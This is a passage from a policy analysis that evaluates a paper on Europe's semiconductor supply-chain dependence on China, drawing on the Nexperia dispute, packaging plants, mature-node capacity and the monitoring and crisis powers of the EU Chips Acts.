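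However, this works only for products designed that way from the start. Semiconductor Engineering's *Advanced Packaging* points out that joining several chips also creates more opportunities for tampering. Fraunhofer IZM says common standards and design rules for this kind of assembly do not exist yet. The approach is promising for sensitive equipment, but it does not support the paper's simpler claim about sending ordinary wafers to a trusted packaging plant.

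### From Hamburg to Dongguan

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, shows what can happen when a government withholds packaged chips. It ships more than 110 billion simple components a year, such as diodes and transistors. Many begin as wafers in its Hamburg fab. Before the dispute, Nexperia sent wafers from Europe to its plant in Dongguan, in southern China, which cut, packaged and tested the chips. The finished parts went to suppliers that build electronic units for carmakers. About 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from Dongguan, the head of its Chinese subsidiary said in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

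On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister used a 1952 law, the Goods Availability Act, to take partial control of Nexperia's decisions. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) cites serious governance failures and a threat to technological knowledge in Europe. The order froze the company's assets, intellectual property, activities and staffing for a year, and no minister had used the law before, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). In October the Enterprise Chamber, a Dutch court for company disputes, separately suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and placed all but one of the shares under an administrator.

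China responded in early October by banning exports of finished Nexperia parts. The Hamburg fab could still make wafers, but most of the chips on them could no longer reach European customers. Each part costs very little, but a control unit does not work if one is missing. Within weeks, Honda had stopped production at a plant in Mexico, and the German supplier Bosch had cut working hours.

Nexperia's headquarters then stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in late October, saying the Chinese subsidiary had not paid for them. This broke the supply chain in a second place. Beijing began to allow exports again in November, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) calls the Chinese measures a show of goodwill. But the suspension did not lift the court's measures or restart the wafer shipments.

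On 11 February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into Nexperia's management and kept its earlier measures in place. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* describes how a rift between the Chinese divisions and those in Europe and Southeast Asia "severely disrupted" the production chain. The court found signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy without internal consultation as sanctions approached. It did not judge whether the minister had been right to intervene.

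Nexperia now operates as two companies. The headquarters controls the fabs in Hamburg and Manchester and the packaging plants in Malaysia and the Philippines, while the Chinese subsidiary runs plants in Dongguan and Wuxi. In September 2026 the subsidiary said that Chinese wafers were replacing European ones and that its three main product lines would have a wholly Chinese supply chain by the end of the year. In November Nexperia sued Wingtech, the Chinese subsidiary and Zhang in the Netherlands for an estimated $2 billion, accusing them of setting up a competing supply chain (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain in China*).

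Wingtech had already sued in China for RMB 8 billion, and a Chinese court froze Nexperia's stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries. Evertiq's *Chinese court freezes Nexperia assets worth €270 million* (2026) puts the value of those stakes at about €274 million. Dutch and Chinese courts are also in conflict over Nexperia's patents and trademarks. Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports that on 2 November a court in The Hague barred the Chinese subsidiary from using a Chinese judgment to limit Nexperia's rights in the EU.

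### How serious was the dependence?

Lee and Kleinhans wrote in June 2021 that other countries could replicate packaging relatively easily, because it needs less capital than fabrication. The Nexperia case is partly consistent with this. Analysts at S&P Global noted during the crisis that other companies made substitutes for Nexperia's parts. In February 2026, Vimal saw no sign of a new shortage (*Dutch court orders Nexperia probe, keeps interim controls in place*), and by March carmakers had found solutions, according to CMS's *Europe's chip crisis* (2026). People in the industry told Yicai Global that some rivals had expanded production in 2026, probably partly because they had taken customers from Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary.

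But a small stock of parts runs out before a carmaker can replace the supplier. Carmakers have to test and approve a substitute before using it, and Nexperia's plants in Malaysia and the Philippines could not immediately take over from the plant that handled most of its shipments. Ending the dependence would therefore have been easy over a year, but very hard in a month. A larger stock of these cheap parts would have given carmakers time to switch, probably at a much lower cost than a new packaging plant.

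The Chinese subsidiary, in turn, needed wafers. It started looking for replacements in the last quarter of 2025 and reached early production in July and August 2026. Europe's control of the wafers gave it some leverage over Dongguan for most of a year, but also gave the subsidiary a strong reason to find Chinese suppliers. Neither side was likely to regain the customers and trust it had lost.

Chinese ownership made the conflict worse because the local managers could turn to a Chinese parent company when they broke with headquarters. But an export ban does not require Chinese ownership. Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics also package chips in China, and Beijing could stop exports from those plants too. The location of packaging is therefore a real security concern, although the best evidence for it is an export ban four years after the paper, not the tampering that the paper emphasised.

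### Advanced packaging

The competitiveness argument is that a region that makes excellent wafers but cannot do advanced packaging may lose orders to one that does both. Making transistors smaller is increasingly expensive, and advanced packaging is another way to improve performance. It puts chips in the same package so that data has less distance to travel between them, which also saves energy. This takes more expensive equipment and more engineering knowledge than ordinary packaging.

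China has an additional motive to develop advanced packaging, which offers a way to work around SMIC's lack of ASML's most advanced machines. JCET was already using these methods in 2021, but they brought in only about a fifth of the revenue of China's leading packaging firms in 2019. Lee and Kleinhans named TSMC as the leader and Intel as another large investor. As with processor design, Europe was falling behind Taiwanese and American companies at least as much as Chinese ones.

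Belgium's imec, France's CEA-Leti and Germany's Fraunhofer institutes already had extensive experience in packaging research, and European firms such as BESI were among the leading suppliers of packaging equipment, but Europe was weaker in production. In *Europe's Dependence on Chinese Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a chapter for a January 2022 report edited by the China researcher Tim Rühlig, Kleinhans and Lee again called for a stronger European advanced packaging industry and close cooperation with allies. This is a sensible industrial policy, but it would have done little for Nexperia's customers, who needed ordinary packaging for very simple chips.

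### Plants in Europe and Southeast Asia

The main objection to subsidising packaging plants in Europe is cost. A government grant can pay for a building and machines, but it does not lower wages later, and Asian plants also benefit from their size. Kleinhans and Lee accept that Europe will keep relying heavily on Taiwan and China for these reasons. They reply that advanced packaging adds more value, and according to the June report, more automation should make labour costs less important. This answer is reasonable for high-performance processors but much less convincing for diodes that sell for a few cents.

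The projects announced since then have had mixed results. In July 2025 Intel dropped its plans for a large packaging plant near Wrocław in Poland and a fab in Magdeburg. At the same time, it said it would move packaging work from Costa Rica to its larger sites in Vietnam and Malaysia, which shows how strongly Asia still attracts this work. In December 2024 the European Commission approved €1.3 billion in Italian aid for an advanced packaging plant that Silicon Box, a company from Singapore, planned in Novara. GlobalFoundries, which makes wafers in Dresden, chose a cheaper option and agreed in 2023 to move some of its packaging equipment to an existing plant in Porto owned by the American firm Amkor.

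The 2023 Chips Act helps to fund a €730 million Fraunhofer-led pilot line for advanced packaging, and Chips Act 2.0 would emphasise that technology more. The Polish government has also argued for a subsidy project shared by several EU countries that would cover advanced packaging. These measures all favour new technology. A European plant for ordinary diodes and transistors, the parts that carmakers ran out of in 2025, would have difficulty qualifying for state aid as the first of its kind.

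For ordinary chips, the Southeast Asian partnerships that the paper proposed are the more realistic remedy. Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics already have substantial packaging plants in Malaysia, with experienced workers and lower costs than in Europe. Lee and Kleinhans doubted that moving work to Southeast Asia would remove security concerns, because the region's economies are closely tied to China's, and the December paper notes that Malaysia's government works with Huawei on cybersecurity. These doubts matter for a chip that someone might want to tamper with, but less for a Nexperia transistor, since Beijing cannot order a factory in Malaysia to stop exports as it did in Dongguan.

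## Who should watch the chip supply chain, and how?

Before a government can decide which chips should no longer go through China, it has to know which ones do and who else could handle them. Kleinhans and Lee recommend continuous mapping of the supply chain to provide this information. They think one-time studies and ad hoc task forces cannot keep up with such a complex, fast-changing industry. A fab alone uses around 300 chemicals and more than 50 types of specialised machine.

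The December paper leaves open how governments and companies should divide the work. In *Testimony before the U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission*, a body that advises Congress, Kleinhans (2022) argued that governments should have permanent units that map long-term dependencies. These units should start with data that industry associations, market analysts and banks already hold, and ask companies only for what is missing. Chipmakers and their customers should watch for shortages from week to week. Carmakers know their own orders better than any ministry, but they misjudged those orders in 2020, so governments have some reason not to leave the watching entirely to them.

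### Would more fabs in China help?

The map is meant to help Europe weigh the value of more Chinese fabs in a shortage against the danger of depending on them. Kleinhans and Lee mention the case of SK Hynix, a South Korean company that makes about 15% of the world's DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, at a plant in China. In 2021 the United States opposed the company's plan to install ASML's most advanced machines there. Blocking the upgrade kept the technology out of China, but it also put a significant part of the world's memory supply at risk of falling behind.

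Mature-node chips are the harder case for Europe, whose carmakers and industrial companies use them in large numbers. The June report noted China's growing capacity, but the December paper offers no specific remedy. According to figures in Kleinhans's testimony, at the end of 2020 China had more capacity than any other country at 180 nm and above, and was second to Taiwan between 40 and 180 nm. Between early 2017 and early 2022, fabs in China, including foreign-owned ones, received $94 billion worth of equipment, none of it for the newest nodes. That was 2.6 times as much as fabs in the United States received.

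The market research firm TrendForce forecast in October 2023 that China's share of world capacity at 28 nm and older would rise from 29% that year to 33% in 2027, which would still leave about two thirds of this mature-node capacity outside China. The industry association SEMI expected in 2024 that chipmakers in China would reach a capacity of 10.1 million wafers a month in 2025, nearly a third of the world total across all nodes. However, China's share can be much higher for a particular type of chip than on average, and only detailed mapping would reveal that.

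Chinese fabs might not help Europe much in a shortage. The December paper itself cites a report that Chinese authorities told fabs to serve domestic customers first during the power cuts of late 2021. Kleinhans also told the commission that more fabs in the United States would not have spared carmakers the shortage, because much of it came from poor purchasing decisions. If that is right, more fabs in China would not have helped them much either. The trade-off is less balanced than the paper suggests, since the benefit to Europe is uncertain and would be smallest when China itself was short of chips.

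Price matters as well. In *Dominance by Design*, testimony to the same commission, Stewart (2025) accused China of using its dominance in such chips to suppress prices and coerce other countries. China's intentions are hard to prove, but whatever they are, subsidised fabs can sell at prices that unsubsidised European fabs cannot match. Buyers benefit at first, but have fewer alternatives if European fabs then close.

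The United States has responded mainly with trade measures. It raised its tariff on Chinese semiconductors to 50% in January 2025. That December, after an investigation into China's mature-node chips, it announced a further tariff but set the rate at zero until June 2027. From December 2027, federal agencies may not buy products that contain chips from SMIC or two Chinese memory makers. This ban may matter more than its narrow scope suggests, because it covers chips inside finished products, which a tariff on chips misses.

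Europe has relied more on subsidies. In August 2024, for example, the European Commission approved €5 billion in German aid for a TSMC-led fab in Dresden, which will make chips at 12 to 28 nm for carmakers and industry. Chips Act 2.0 would make such aid easier to justify, because a plant could count as the first of its kind even if Europe already had something similar, provided it was needed to reduce excessive dependence on imports. SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026) reported in June that the Commission was also planning new tools against supply-chain dependence and overcapacity.

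The European Commission's proposal also tries to influence buyers. Public bodies that buy critical infrastructure could ask bidders where their chips come from, but could not use the answers to choose the winner. The Commission could also designate industries such as carmaking as "risk-prone" and recommend that companies in them find second suppliers. If companies ignored the advice, the Commission could require them to have second suppliers or hold stocks. This is the closest the proposal comes to remedying dependence on Chinese mature-node chips. Governments and armed forces buy only about 1% of the world's chips, as Kleinhans pointed out, and chipmakers will not build plants in safer places unless their main customers are willing to pay more.

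### How China watches its own industry

China has many bodies that could collect information. Kleinhans and Lee point to the senior steering groups that guide chip policy and the national and provincial funds that invest in the industry. The Data Security Law of 2021 lets the authorities obtain data to safeguard national security. A counter-sanctions law lets them punish foreign companies for complying with foreign measures that China considers discriminatory, which gives those companies a reason to cooperate with Beijing.

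Chinese local governments also do some mapping. The southern city of Jiangmen planned to work with companies to identify key suppliers and bottlenecks, and Chongqing drew up a separate policy for each industrial chain. Some local governments appoint one company to lead the others in carrying out official guidance.

The most concrete example is an investigation that began in August 2021. China's market regulator had been monitoring the price of car chips and suspected distributors of exploiting the shortage. It fined three of them a total of RMB 2.5 million, according to the Chinese financial news site STCN, which reported that chips worth RMB 10 had sold for more than RMB 400. The December paper mentions fines of up to RMB 1 million but converts this to €370,000, nearly three times the correct amount. The regulator acted quickly, within about two months. But a fortyfold price increase is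 easy to notice, so the case is weak evidence of how well Beijing understands the rest of the chain.

Kleinhans and Lee admit that the extent of this visibility is unclear and that they don't know whether local involvement helps or hinders companies. They had also been unsure in June whether the chip industry's national steering group, created in 2014 under a vice-premier, was still active. HSMC's collapse suggests that local officials in Wuhan knew too little about a company they had funded. There is good evidence that China can demand information from companies, but much less evidence that it uses the information well.

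### What the United States asked for in 2021

In September 2021 the US Commerce Department asked chip companies around the world for detailed information about their business. The request was voluntary, but the Biden administration said it could use emergency legislation to compel answers. The governments of Taiwan and South Korea publicly worried that disclosure could harm their companies. TSMC and Samsung replied by the November deadline but reportedly left out detailed customer data.

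Kleinhans and Lee call the request highly intrusive and conclude that governments will learn more by cooperating. This is probably true of the EU, which has less power over TSMC and Samsung than Washington does. Still, pressure did get answers from the largest chipmakers, though they left out the most useful information for anticipating a shortage, namely which customers depend on which fab.

The U.S. government also lacked a permanent body for this work. In November 2022, five months after Kleinhans testified, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress in *U.S. Supply Chain* to create an office to coordinate supply-chain resilience across the government.

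### What became of the four recommendations

The first of the paper's four recommendations on mapping was to enlarge the EU Observatory of Critical Technologies, part of the Commission's in-house research service. Kleinhans and Lee wanted it to have a team of experts for each critical technology and to report regularly on the health of the chip supply chain. But the Commission had designed the Observatory mainly for defence and space, and planned for it to send national governments a classified report every two years. The EU accepted the idea of permanent mapping, but the 2023 Chips Act gave the job to the Commission and the new European Semiconductor Board rather than to the Observatory. The mapping article in Chips Act 2.0 does not mention the Observatory.

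The second was a working group on resilience within the European Alliance on Processors and Semiconductor Technologies, where companies and the Commission could agree on what information to share. The alliance was slow to start and made little progress on this. Under Chips Act 2.0, a new Industrial Alliance for Semiconductors would replace it, and the Semiconductor Board would hear from the new alliance's steering committee at least once a year. Companies would share information through a separate data platform.

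The EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for ministers and commissioners, did more at first. Kleinhans and Lee hoped it would develop good practice for sharing information with industry. In December 2022 the two sides agreed to warn each other early about disruptions in chip supply and to exchange information about their subsidies. They extended both arrangements for three years in April 2024, at the Council's sixth meeting, the last before Donald Trump returned to office. Such a forum depends on both sides wanting it. By June 2026 the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece had joined Pax Silica, a newer US-led initiative on technology supply chains, according to SEMI Europe.

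Progress has been steadier on the fourth recommendation, partnerships with Asian chip economies. The EU concluded digital partnerships with Japan and South Korea in 2022 and with Singapore in 2023, and signed a memorandum with Japan in July 2023 that includes early warning of chip shortages. Relations with Taiwan are more limited, as Kleinhans and Lee expected, because closer ties would provoke Beijing. Under Chips Act 2.0, companies from countries with a procurement agreement with the EU would count as domestic for many purposes. This should include firms from Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan, which, unlike China and Malaysia, have joined the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement.

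### Monitoring and crisis powers

The 2023 Chips Act works in stages. In normal times, the Commission and the Semiconductor Board map the industry and follow early-warning indicators, such as unusually long delivery times or sudden price rises. National authorities monitor the most important companies. Firms supply information voluntarily at this stage. If an authority sees a serious risk, it alerts the Commission, which calls an extraordinary meeting of the Board.

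The strongest powers apply only after the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, formally declares a crisis on a proposal from the Commission. For up to 12 months at a time, the Commission can then demand information from chip companies and fine those that mislead it or fail to answer. It can require certain plants, mainly ones with special status or public support, to fill urgent orders before others. It can also buy chips on behalf of member states that ask it to.

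These powers would have been of limited use in the shortage that prompted them. A crisis exists only if a lack of chips prevents the supply or repair of essential products in critical sectors, to the point of seriously harming those sectors. These sectors include energy, transport, health and defence, but not car manufacturing. An order to prioritise production also works only if a European plant can make the chip needed. The Council did not declare a crisis in the Act's first two years, and Chips Act 2.0 would not change the conditions for declaring one.

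Monitoring has also been disappointing. The Commission's own evaluation found that the Board had greatly improved coordination between governments, but data collection was fragmented and gave only "partial system-level visibility". There is no sign that official monitoring gave warning of the Nexperia dispute. The Commission and member states held their first exercise for a chip supply disruption only in 2025, and a manual for handling a real disruption is due by mid-2027. European Parliament Research's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026) lists the authorities' lack of information about supply chains among the five causes of the problems the new law is meant to solve.

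Chips Act 2.0 would let the Commission send companies binding requests for information as soon as a serious disruption threatened, without waiting for the Council to declare a crisis. The Commission would also spend about €70 million on the data platform, which companies would run themselves. The platform would combine their data into a digital model of the supply chain, test how the model responds to shocks, and warn members of risks. Only plants that receive special status under the Act would have to join.

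### The objection about confidential data

Chip companies have good reasons to keep their data to themselves. A competitor who saw a company's customer list and order volumes would know whom to approach and how much capacity the company had left. Sharing prices or production plans can also break competition law. And a database of Europe's weak points would be an attractive target for a foreign government.

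Kleinhans replied that governments should not "struggle with companies" over such data, since they could learn a great deal from existing sources. The European Commission relies on safeguards instead. Members of the platform would see only their own data and anonymous summaries, and could not exchange prices, costs or production levels. The platform could answer requests only from the Commission, unless European or national law obliged it to answer others. Members would also be exempt from direct requests before a crisis. The Commission estimates that answering one request would take a large firm up to ten working days and cost about €2,800.

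Another rule, a response to events in 2021, would apply during a crisis. A European chip company that received a request for information from a foreign government would have to share the request and its answer with the Commission. The Commission would then at least have the information that the company had given to, for example, the US or Chinese government.

The safeguards should persuade more companies to take part, but they also make the map less useful. Anonymous totals can show that Europe buys most of some component from China without revealing that a single plant packages it, which is the fact a government most needs to know. The proposal partly deals with this by requiring the platform to tell the Commission about expected disruptions. The definition of a domestic company also takes ownership into account, so a European chipmaker with a Chinese parent might be unable to join. The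 Commission would then have to send it individual requests.

### Export controls and investment screening

Kleinhans and Lee recommend that the Observatory work closely with national governments' export control units, because these already have considerable expertise in chip technology. They also want the EU to use the Trade and Technology Council to anticipate American measures, such as a bill then before Congress to screen American investments abroad in critical technologies.

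Good mapping would also make export controls easier to judge. The Chinese stockpiling of 2020, for example, was a side effect of American controls. Kleinhans warned that broad export controls reduce the sales that pay for research. At the time, China bought more than 30% of the world's chipmaking equipment, and equipment makers spent 10 to 15% of their revenue on research. A government that knew how much its suppliers depended on China could estimate this cost before imposing controls.

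The EU and its members have since gone well beyond the paper. The Netherlands began requiring licences for some of ASML's older but still advanced machines in September 2023, and the Commission added chipmaking equipment to the EU's common list of controlled goods in September 2025. The American screening of outbound investment that Kleinhans and Lee had anticipated took effect in January 2025. That month, the Commission recommended, but did not require, that member states review their companies' investments abroad in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology. In December 2025, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed that every member state must screen foreign takeovers in sensitive sectors, including semiconductors.
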